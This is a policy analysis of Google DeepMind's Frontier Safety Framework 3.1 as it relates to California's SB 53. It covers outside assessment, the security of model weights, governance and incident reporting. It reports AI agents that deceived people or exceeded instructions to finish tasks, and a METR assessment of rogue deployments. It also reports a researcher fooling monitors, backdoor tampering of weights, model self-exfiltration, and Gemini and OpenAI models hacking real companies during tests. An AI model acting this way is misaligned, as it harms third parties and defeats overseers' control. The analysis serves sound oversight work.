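The most thorough outside assessment Google has taken part in examined the danger from AI agents that companies use internally, rather than testing a product. METR, a non-profit evaluator, published it in May 2026 as its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff use agents.

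METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. To test what the agents could do, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. To judge whether they would try to do harm, it relied mainly on real incidents, some of which the companies had reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. To assess the safeguards, it studied how the companies monitor their agents and whether the models' written reasoning reveals what they are doing.

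METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running once a company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

The evidence about motive is less alarming than the claim. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no case of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power. It also found the agents much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering, which is broadly what Google had reported about Gemini 3 Pro.

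METR states these conclusions for the four companies together, so they don't show whether Google's agents or safeguards were better or worse than the others'. The most thorough check on safeguards took place at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's monitoring and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had also been reading his notes, as they could read a model's reasoning. There is no comparable published result for Google's monitoring.

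Even so, METR's study comes closer to what element 5 describes than anything in the FSF, because an outside body examined both a catastrophic risk and the defences against it. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies, including Google DeepMind, have given it access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but METR still depends on access that a company could refuse next time if it disliked the findings. METR thinks such company-wide assessments could be done periodically. The FSF does not commit Google to taking part again.

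### New laws and promises

Two further California bills on the supply of outside assessors became law in September 2026. The 2025 version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have allowed the Attorney General to designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to apply, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow conduct rules. It would have placed no duties on the companies they examine.

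If the signed laws keep those designs, SB 813 would affect Google only if it seeks certification, and AB 1405 would affect it only through the auditors it hires. Neither would require Google to commission an audit. A California statute signed in September normally takes effect on the following 1 January, so neither law will probably apply before 2027, and some duties may start later. The two laws could make a future audit requirement more practical, because the state would have a register of auditors and some experience of certifying models.

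In its June 2026 policy paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google suggests going further at the federal level by having independent auditors check every year whether each frontier developer has followed its own published framework. The auditors would report to the FARO, the industry-funded regulator that Google wants Congress to consider. The audits would be "procedural" at first, but auditors could examine the models themselves once the FARO had adopted technical standards.

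An annual check of this kind would fill much of the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation describes, because someone outside the company would be looking for broken commitments. Google also wants three protections for companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards. Companies could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The final report would go to the FARO in confidence.

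The first protection is the most worrying because an auditor who mainly reads model cards will have trouble discovering that one is wrong. Confidentiality is easier to defend, since a report on weak security would help thieves, but a public summary could leave out the dangerous details.

A procedural audit can also be no more demanding than the framework it checks. If Google promises to consult outside experts "as needed" and consults none, the auditor has little to object to. Such an audit would not by itself be the outside risk assessment that element 5 refers to, because it checks whether Google followed its process, not whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. In the same paper, Google lists what it thinks a frontier AI framework should contain. The list closely follows SB 53 on thresholds, mitigations, security, incidents and governance, but leaves out third-party assessment.

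The proposal doesn't bind Google, because it is addressed to federal policymakers and has no start date. But Google writes that developers "could also contract with independent auditors" before national benchmarks exist, and nothing prevents Google from hiring one now.

Google came closest to promising outside assessment on 29 September 2026, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. The accord provides for an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times describes it as voluntary, with pledges of stronger internal controls and monitoring. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

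Google could make the promise legally binding in California by writing it into the FSF. If Google named an external auditor in the FSF, or just committed to an outside assessment before releasing any model that reaches a CCL, SB 53 would require it to comply.

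## How does Google say it protects unreleased model weights?

Google says it protects its models with the security infrastructure it uses across the company, and it recommends stronger protection once a model reaches a CCL. For CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google recommends security meant to stop criminals and dishonest employees. It recommends security meant to stop most state hackers only for a model that could automate AI research. The FSF covers theft much better than tampering, and it lets Google accept less security than it recommends.

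Element 7 of SB 53 concerns a developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The statute doesn't define "unreleased", but it probably means weights the developer hasn't published. Gemini's weights would then count as unreleased even though the public uses Gemini, because the model runs on Google's servers and users never receive the weights.

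### Why stolen or altered weights are dangerous

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, contain most of what its developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. By comparison, RAND estimated that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent in computing for about 750 words.

Theft also defeats most of the safeguards that Google builds around a model. Google monitors conversations and suspends accounts on its own systems, so neither measure affects a copy running elsewhere. A stolen model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove that with further training. When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced recommended security levels in version 2.0, it warned that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards". A company also cannot recall weights that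 have spread online. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

An employee or intruder could alter the weights without stealing them, for example by weakening the model's refusals or training it to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. If this happened after Google's safety tests, Google would be offering customers a model it had never tested.

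### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that each should be able to stop. Google uses this scale and has added a level of its own:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where Google recommends it |
|---|---|---|
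| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Nowhere |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Only as the baseline for 2+ |
| 2+ (Google's addition) | The same, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | CBRN, cyber and manipulation CCLs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Machine learning R&D acceleration CCL |
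| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers and intelligence agencies | Machine learning R&D automation CCL |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nowhere |

Google recommends SL4 for the automation CCL because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly build much more powerful ones. It recommends SL3 for the acceleration CCL because it expects faster progress to come from models working within larger systems, which makes the weights less valuable on their own. It recommends no level for either of its Tracked Capability Levels. Google doesn't recommend SL5 for any model, which is understandable because RAND considered that level impossible to achieve in 2024.

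### What Security Level 2+ adds

In version 3.0, Google DeepMind recommended plain SL2 for the three misuse CCLs. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework raises the recommendation to 2+, for which the additional measures "may include":

- dedicated insider risk teams;
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access;
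- reviews of training data for signs of tampering;
- a requirement to process untrusted inputs in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments;
- advanced red-teaming, in which testers imitate well-resourced attackers;
- active searches for intruders, and incident response at all hours.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI author, describes this as one of the main improvements in the new version, especially as AI companies increasingly recognise insider threats as serious.

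The additional measures target much the same attackers as RAND's SL3 but leave out some of the protections RAND considers most important against insiders. RAND wants companies to give fewer people access to the weights, require them to use software that hinders copying, and maintain two independent layers of security. Google mentions hardening access to the weights in general terms but lists measures to "prevent unilateral access" only at level 3.

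Suppose an engineer with legitimate access decides to copy a model that has reached the cyber CCL. He passed his background check years ago, so Google would depend on its insider risk team to notice him. If Google required a second person to approve access, he would also need an accomplice. Google may already have this rule for all its weights, but it doesn't list it among its examples for 2+.

Google now recommends extra measures at the CBRN level against the attackers SL3 is meant to stop, but its explanation supports only plain SL2. In both versions, Google argues that the people who would gain the most help with a weapon are unlikely to be as good at stealing weights as those attackers. The argument also works only if the thief and the weapon-maker are the same person. A criminal gang could steal the weights and sell them to a terrorist group, or publish them for anyone to use.

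### Tampering

Google's text is strongest on theft by outsiders, and level 2+ now covers theft by insiders reasonably well. The text is weaker on unauthorised modification. Version 3.1 says Google's security measures should prevent it, but RAND's levels were always a poor basis for that promise because RAND limited its report to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights and left the protection of a model's integrity for others to study. A company could therefore fully meet one of RAND's levels without any specific defence against tampering.

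Many of the same controls also help prevent tampering, since an intruder who can't reach the weights can't change them. Google lists one measure aimed directly at tampering, the review of training data. This could catch harmful examples planted in the data, but not edits to the finished weights. Google could detect such edits by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights after training and checking it before each release, but the FSF doesn't mention a check like this.

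RAND lists Google among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and cites a 2010 *Wired* article about hackers who breached Google and had the ability to alter source code. The attack is too old to be good evidence about Google's present defences, but it makes tampering more than a theoretical concern.

Google says its security measures also protect against a model "exfiltrating itself", meaning copying its own weights to a computer outside Google's control. In this respect Google goes further than element 7, which refers to "parties", a word that most naturally means people and organisations.

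### Goals without benchmarks

RAND published a benchmark for each level, listing the concrete measures it considers the minimum for meeting that level's goal. The SL2 benchmark includes storing weights only on servers, logging all sensitive interactions with them and requiring hardware security keys. Google adopts the goals without the benchmarks, so a reader of the FSF can't tell whether Google lets its researchers keep weights on their laptops. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says researchers at AI companies sometimes still do this, though he expects the practice to decline.

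Google has good reasons to want some flexibility, since security methods change quickly and a detailed plan could help an attacker. But RAND warns that a company can follow an overly flexible framework and still be insecure. Its experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. The case for leaving out concrete measures is therefore weakest at SL2, the baseline for three of Google's five CCLs.

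Some details would also be safe to publish, since a thief learns little from being told that a company encrypts its weights. A framework hosted by METR (2025) lists encryption, limits on unmonitored internal access and protections against insiders as measures for unreleased weights. Google used to give slightly more information about its own baseline. A footnote in version 3.0 listed types of measure that SL2 might include, such as physical security, authentication and secure storage. Version 3.1 describes what 2+ adds but drops that footnote.

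### When Google may accept less

Google calls its security levels "recommended" and presents them as the minimum that the whole industry should apply. It believes they will be of limited use to society unless every frontier developer adopts them. But once one of its own models reaches a CCL, Google must either apply the recommended level or judge its existing security adequate before developing the model further. It gives two examples of when lower security could be adequate, or at least acceptable: when the model is as well protected as comparable models, or when the benefits of openly releasing its weights outweigh the risks.

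The comparison with other models makes sense when someone has already published the weights of an equally capable model, because a thief would then gain little by stealing Google's. The framework hosted by METR has a similar exception, but limits it to models less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market. Google's exception is broader, because it could apply even when the only comparable model belongs to a rival that keeps its weights private but protects them badly.

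Better security at Google would still be useful in that situation. Suppose Google and a rival each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one of the models is stolen is then 19%. If Google reduces its risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 11%. The benefit would be smaller if thieves who failed at Google then tried the rival, but it would disappear only if they always succeeded there.

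Google would also struggle to make the comparison accurately, since the speaker in *Security* notes that AI companies' actual security levels are not public.

The exception for open release raises a different problem, because a company can't reverse the decision to publish weights, and users could remove the model's safeguards. RAND agrees that there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download, and element 7 would no longer apply to them. RAND would base the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. Google also weighs the benefits, but the FSF doesn't explain how it would compare them with the risk of, for example, a chemical attack.

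The first version of the framework was stricter about missing protections. In 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached its evaluation thresholds before the right mitigations were ready, the company would put further development or deployment on hold, or add protocols to keep the model from reaching a CCL without appropriate security. Version 3.1 has no equivalent passage. It still implies that Google must stop developing a model if the company judges the security inadequate, unless it uses one of the exceptions. The Future of Life Institute has urged Google to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

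### Why Google stops at 2+ for cyberattacks

Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at hacking, but it recommends security level 2+, which addresses only non-state attackers. It argues that if someone stole such a model, automated defences and changes in people's behaviour would limit the damage, so higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

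RAND says SL4 reduces productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do, and may require companies to change how they set up their data centres. Google is also right that defenders can benefit from the same technology. If a software company uses a model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it, a stolen copy of the model is less useful to the attacker.

However, this defence requires defenders to know about the danger and have time to respond. A state that stole the weights would have good reason to hide the theft, and RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. Hospitals and water companies often update their systems slowly, so they could remain exposed even after a fix was available. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo considers the threat state hackers pose to AI systems serious enough to call for a national effort to reach the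 highest of the security levels he helped RAND define.

Nevo also expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable, which could weaken the case for 2+ even against criminals. RAND assumes defenders need to prepare at SL3, but not at SL2, for attackers who use unknown software flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of such flaws in the first half of 2026 and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 per run. A small gang with a similar model might soon have abilities that RAND in 2024 associated with much larger groups. Google's red-teaming and threat hunting should help against such a gang, but they add to a baseline designed for weaker attackers.

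Google's argument about cost also doesn't explain why it stops at 2+ rather than full SL3, which would add stronger controls on insiders without requiring a defence against intelligence agencies. The argument only explains why Google might not want to defend a hacking model against states, as SL4 would require.

### Models that have not reached a CCL

SB 53 covers the unreleased weights of every frontier model, while Google's recommended security levels apply only to models that have reached a CCL. For example, the level recommended for the cyber CCL did not apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had reached only the alert threshold.

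For such models, Google's answer to element 7 is its general approach to security. Google says it uses its common security infrastructure and its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) to apply "state-of-the-art" protections to every layer of its AI systems, from data and infrastructure to models and applications. SAIF has six elements:

- strong security foundations;
- detection of and response to threats;
- automated defences;
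- consistent controls across platforms;
- controls that adapt to new threats;
- risk assessments that cover the whole system.

Google also subjects its infrastructure to penetration testing. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its post on version 3.0 that it applies security measures before a model reaches a CCL as part of its standard approach to development. It also says in the FSF that its overall security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels.

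These statements probably satisfy element 7 for models below a CCL, since it requires only a description, but they are too general to show how well Google protects any particular weights. "Strong security foundations" could describe a system that stops only amateurs or one that stops most criminals. Google could fix this by committing to at least SL2 for all unreleased frontier weights, which would require little change if its security already exceeds that level.

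A general minimum would also protect models whose abilities Google has not yet measured. Google's full assessment may come as late as the first external release, so a model could reach a CCL in development before Google knew that its weights needed stronger security. Alert thresholds reduce this risk if Google tests early enough. But they may not give enough warning for the highest security levels, because RAND expects some of the most demanding measures to take years to put in place.

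### What outsiders know about Google's security

No outside organisation is known to have published a test of how well Google protects its model weights. Google (2025) reports that the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. Certification is evidence of orderly processes, but it doesn't show that Google would stop a skilled thief. The Future of Life Institute gave Google's safety framework a C, but that grade covers far more than security. The institute recommends an independent audit.

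The GovAI author likewise praises what Google has written about 2+, and the post includes no test of Google's defences. RAND's benchmark for SL2 includes mandatory external reviews, and its benchmark for SL3 calls for an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. Google could commission such a review and publish the level of attacker its defences withstood, without revealing how they work.

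## Who inside Google is responsible, and how are incidents handled?

The FSF does not name anyone responsible for carrying it out. It says Google has a governance structure, and it gives an unnamed "governance function" the final say over some releases. Version 3.1 mentions learning from incidents but does not explain how Google recognises a serious one, who responds, or when the company tells the state.

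Element 9 of SB 53 covers the internal governance that ensures a company carries out its framework, and element 8 the identification of and response to critical safety incidents.

### The governance paragraph

Section 4 of version 3.1, "Governance and Accountability", is a single 57-word paragraph. In it, Google DeepMind describes its governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive". It says that it has clearly defined who assesses and mitigates risks "across all levels of the organization", and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures.

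"Well-established", "comprehensive" and "clearly defined" are Google's opinions of its structure, and they don't tell a reader what the structure looks like. The paragraph's concrete content is that three kinds of review exist and that staff can pass a problem up to someone more senior. Other parts of the FSF say a little more about who decides what:

| Decision | Who makes it, according to the FSF |
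|---|---|
| Whether a model has reached a capability level | "We", with experts "as needed" |
| Whether an internal use is high-risk | Not stated |
| Whether security below the recommended level is good enough | "We" |
| Whether a small, low-risk release may skip the full capability assessment | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Whether to release a model that has reached a level | "The appropriate governance function" |
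| Whether to start a high-risk internal deployment of a model at the Stealth TCL or a machine learning R&D CCL | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Review of an updated framework | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

The governance function can block a model's release by withholding approval, but only after someone has decided that the model has reached a level. Google doesn't assign that decision to anyone in particular. When Google found Gemini 3.7 Flash below every level, for example, the FSF didn't require the governance function to check that finding.

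Google's paragraph does not specify who would resolve an escalated dispute or whether a launch would wait for the decision. If a safety researcher thought a new model had reached the cyber CCL and the head of the product team disagreed a week before launch, the researcher could escalate the dispute. It might go to a committee with no stake in the launch, or to the executive who set the launch date. The GovAI author made a similar complaint about blocked releases and internal disagreements. A researcher who lost the argument might be able to use SB 53's whistleblower protections, but employees at a well-governed company should rarely need them.

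Google can reasonably leave out names, since people change jobs and companies reorganise their committees, but that doesn't justify leaving out roles. A statement that a committee independent of the product teams can stop a release would stay accurate through most reorganisations.

The paragraph is new in version 3.1, and Google lists it among the changes. Version 3.0 had no governance section, but Google DeepMind already had an unnamed governance function approve safety cases before a release and unnamed corporate bodies review the framework. The new paragraph adds a general assurance but doesn't identify the people who make the decisions. Its wording is close to the statute's. Google writes of ensuring "the robust implementation of the processes" in the FSF, and element 9 refers to ensuring "implementation of these processes".

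According to the FSF's section on updates, Google reviews the framework and assesses whether it has followed it at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think its adherence has been materially undermined. This is the closest the FSF comes to what element 9 describes, because someone has to check Google's conduct against the framework. Google doesn't promise to publish the result, and it doesn't say that the people checking are independent of the people they check.

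This yearly check and the approval rules are probably just enough to satisfy element 9, since even a thin explanation counts. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

### Could Google put the detail in another document?

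Google also publishes a Responsible AI Progress Report, which would be a natural place to describe its review bodies in more detail. A description there might count towards element 9, depending on how strictly one reads the statute.

On a strict reading, subdivision (a) requires the framework itself to describe the company's approach, so a description in another document would not be enough. Under subdivision (c), developers may publish a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as a model card, but the text in AGORA contains no similar provision for the framework. There is also a practical reason to keep the detail in the framework. If Google named a review committee only in a progress report, it could abolish the committee and leave it out of the next edition, whereas it would probably have to explain publicly why it had removed the committee from the framework.

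The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", which on a lenient reading need not all be in one file. A reader who learns about a committee from a progress report knows as much as one who learns about it from the FSF. The provision on transparency reports is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it allows a company to put a short report inside a longer document, which is different from spreading a framework across several documents.

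The strict reading seems better unless Google makes the other document part of its framework. Google could do that with one sentence in the FSF, but SB 53 would then require it to comply with the adopted text as well. It has not done so, and it says the FSF "complements" its other safety practices. A progress report could still help Google prove that the structure it mentions in the FSF exists.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

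SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The table sets each beside the nearest passage in version 3.1.

| Incident under SB 53 | Harm required | Nearest passage in the FSF |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Death or bodily injury | Round-the-clock incident response, an optional measure at Security Level 2+ |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Harm on the scale of a catastrophe, on the natural reading | Monitoring after release |
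| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Risk assessments for models at the Stealth TCL |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Chain-of-thought monitoring, a possible safeguard at the Stealth TCL |

The last kind excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. It is also the only kind that a company may have to report before anyone is harmed. Lawmakers intended the definition to be narrow. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to cases where someone or something has been harmed.

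If a criminal gang stole the weights of Google's most capable model, SB 53 would not require Google to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury. By then the gang might have sold the weights to others, and the state would have lost the chance to prepare. Other laws might require an earlier report, but SB 53 was supposed to give California early warning. The Legislature wrote in its findings that authorities should learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks".

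A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the deadlines depend on when the developer discovers the incident, a company that monitors its models poorly may have a later deadline. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, combined information about them each year, so outsiders may never learn whether a particular company reported anything.

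### What Google writes about incidents

Version 3.1 has no section on incidents and does not use the term "critical safety incident." Google mainly says that it "strives to learn" from monitoring its models after release, including through its "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents" in the FSF's risk domains. Google adds that what it learns may lead it to update a model's risk assessment, safety case or safeguards. Version 3.0 also mentioned monitoring after release but did not connect it to incidents.

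Google mentions detecting, responding to and reporting incidents but doesn't describe how it does any of them. A reader can't tell what would count as an incident, who would decide, or who would contact the state. Google almost certainly has procedures for this, as any large technology company does, but element 8 requires it to describe its approach in the framework.

Another weakness is that Google's passage on learning from incidents focuses on monitoring after release, which Google calls "post-market monitoring". The passage would not clearly apply if Google's security or research staff discovered that someone had stolen the weights of an unreleased model, or that a model had deceived its developer during training or internal use.

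If Google judges that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL) and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities where sharing would help make frontier AI safer. The information may include the model's characteristics, test results and plans for safeguards. Google writes only that it "aims" to share this information, and it gives no deadline for doing so.

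The clause concerns dangerous models, whereas element 8 concerns harmful events. Suppose Google found that an unreleased model could help amateurs make a nerve agent, and that its safeguards did not work. Google would aim to tell the government, although SB 53 would not require an incident report. Now suppose someone stole the weights of a model below every CCL and used them in an attack that injured one person. SB 53 would require a report if it was a frontier model, but Google's clause would not apply. Google kept the clause's wording from version 3.0 after SB 53 became law.

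The statute's reporting deadlines bind Google whatever it publishes, so Google could fairly argue that repeating them in the FSF would add nothing. That argument doesn't cover the rest of element 8, because the statute doesn't describe how Google looks for incidents or what it does after finding one. Google's treatment of element 8 is clearly more open to challenge than its treatment of the other element.

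### The Gemini break-ins of May 2026

In May 2026, the Israeli security firm Irregular tested Gemini's hacking skills in a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve information from a target's systems. The target was a fictional company, and the model was supposed to have no internet access. But the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and the fictional company had the same name as a real one.

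The model broke into the systems of three real companies. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the model got into one by guessing passwords. It got into the other two with login details it found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the target as a real company, and Kerns (2026) adds in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly retrieved no information. This is reassuring, but the account comes largely from Google and Irregular, and the model stopped only after it had broken in.

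Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had made sure the three companies knew but had seen no need for public disclosure because the model did no damage. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that a Google spokesperson also said the company had notified authorities, without specifying which ones or when.

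Google told the press that it did not consider the model's behaviour an example of misalignment, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model thought the websites were part of the test, which would mean it was doing its assigned task in the wrong place. Irregular says the break-ins by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, similarly sees one badly configured test environment as more a problem of managing suppliers than of losing control of four models.

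Blaming the supplier leaves open who was responsible inside the AI companies. A source told Sabin's outlet, Axios, that the companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards. If that was true of Google's test, someone at Google should have settled the terms before handing over the model. The FSF doesn't indicate who that would be.

### Did Google have to report it?

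Based on the public facts, the break-ins were not a critical safety incident. Nobody is known to have accessed or altered Gemini's weights. The conduct resembles one part of the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. Even if Google had lost control of the model, no one was injured. There is also no public evidence that the model deceived Google.

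The test setting alone would not have exempted Google from reporting. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment, but developers must report any critical safety incident involving a frontier model, whether or not they have deployed it. It is also unclear whether this was a frontier model, since the press accounts do not identify the version.

California's response to a more serious case supports this conclusion. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. The state said even this attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047 instead.

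There is a good argument for requiring companies to report near misses, because an accident that hurts nobody can reveal the same weakness as one that kills. Four companies had the same problem with the same supplier, and if the first to notice had been required to tell the state, the others might have learned of it sooner. But AI agents make small mistakes constantly, so a broad duty could overwhelm the Office of Emergency Services with trivial reports. The Legislature could limit the burden by requiring reports only of unauthorised access to outside systems.

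A company can still face legal action over an event it did not have to report. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Attorney General's Office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No similar suit against Google is known.

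### Which part of the FSF applied?

No part of the FSF clearly governed Google's response. The clause on informing governments applies only to a model that has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated risk. Google found Gemini 3.1 Pro below the cyber CCL in February and Gemini 3.7 Flash below it in August, so the model in Irregular's test was probably below it too. If so, Google went beyond what the FSF required when it notified authorities.

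The passage on learning from incidents fits better, because hacking is one of the FSF's risk domains. But it covers monitoring after release, and Sabin describes the exercise as routine testing before deployment. Even if the passage applied, it provides only that Google may update its assessments. It doesn't cover whether to inform the three companies, whom to notify in government or whether to make the break-ins public.

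Google could also have treated the episode as a reason to review the FSF early. The framework has no rules on how outside evaluators should isolate a model from the internet, although Google relies on them to test its models' hacking skills. Google has published no new version since the episode, though a supplier's mistake doesn't necessarily mean the framework is inadequate. Irregular has changed its testing procedures, and Adkins said Google worked with it on those changes.

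Google's escalation procedures presumably determined who received Irregular's warning in July and who decided against a public announcement, but neither is public. Those decisions would have been much harder if, for example, one of the three companies had run a hospital's computer systems and the model's intrusion had shut down life-support equipment. Google might then have had 24 hours to alert an authority. It would also have had to decide whether a model that was following its instructions in the wrong place was out of control, because SB 53 does not define "loss of control". The FSF does not specify who would make that decision.

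## What must Google now state that it once stated by choice?

SB 53 mostly requires Google to publish things it already published by choice, such as its safety framework and a model card for each major release. The law adds deadlines and requires Google to justify changes to the framework. Google must also send the state two kinds of report that it is not known to have made before.

| What Google must state | When | To whom | Did Google do this before 2026? |
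|---|---|---|---|
| Its frontier AI framework | At all times since 1 January 2026 | The public | Yes, since May 2024 |
| A materially modified framework, with a justification | Within 30 days | The public | Largely: it announced versions 2.0 and 3.0 in blog posts |
| A transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | The public | Usually, in model cards, but not always on time |
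| The kind of material it has redacted from these documents, and why | In the published version | The public | No known case |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that Google sets | Office of Emergency Services | No known equivalent |
| A report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | No known equivalent |

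Element 6 of the statute covers how Google revisits its framework, what triggers an update, and how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

### The yearly review

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and to update it "as appropriate". A company can therefore review its framework, change nothing and publish nothing. If Google's work on version 3.1 counts as a review, the next one is due by 17 April 2027.

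In version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the framework "will be updated at least once a year". In version 3.1, it replaced "updated" with "reviewed", which lowered its promise to the statutory minimum. The new wording is sensible, since there is little point in rewriting a document that needs no changes. But SB 53 requires Google to comply with its own framework, so the old wording would have made a yearly update a legal duty. Google hasn't explained the change.

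Google's broad trigger for an earlier review covers serious doubts about the framework's adequacy and about Google's adherence to it. The FSF does not list specific events, such as a serious incident or a new type of model, that would always lead to a review. The trigger is still a criterion, so it probably satisfies that part of element 6.

### What changed in version 3.1

SB 53 doesn't define a "material modification", but the changes in version 3.1 are clearly large enough to count as one.

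Google DeepMind lists six changes at the back of the FSF:

- the new Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for CBRN weapons;
- a combined domain for machine learning R&D and misalignment, with a process for accepting risk at its TCL;
- Security Level 2+, to protect against non-state actors and insiders;
- more detail on risk management;
- a description of internal governance;
- a glossary.

Google also added two short paragraphs to its September 2025 blog post about version 3.0. In them, Flynn and colleagues say that TCLs will help Google "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner" and that Google has provided more detail on its risk management process.

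Google presents all of this as additions or improvements. A comparison of the two versions also shows several places where Google removed or loosened something:

| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Google's account of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassessing an updated model | Required after a meaningful new capability or material improvement | Required only if Google also believes the change could materially undermine its case for accepting the risk | "More detail" on risk management |
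| A model that crosses an alert threshold but is far from the CCL | Google may add further capability assessments | Google may move the alert threshold | "More detail" on risk management |
| Models whose reasoning people can't reliably monitor | An illustrative capability level | No equivalent level | Mentions the merged domain, but not the lost level |
| Internal use of models at a machine learning R&D CCL | Review before "large scale" use | Review before "high-risk" use | None |
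| Keeping the framework current | Yearly update | Yearly review | None |
| Confidence in the process | Google can "reliably prevent" unacceptable deployments | Google can "prevent" them | None |

These changes differ in importance. Dropping "reliably" may just make the wording more modest, and the capability level that was removed was only illustrative. Changing "large scale" internal use to "high-risk" internal use could narrow the coverage, but it could also widen it, because a small team can do dangerous work. However, Google left the old description in its updated blog post, so anyone who reads only the post will see a category that the FSF no longer uses.

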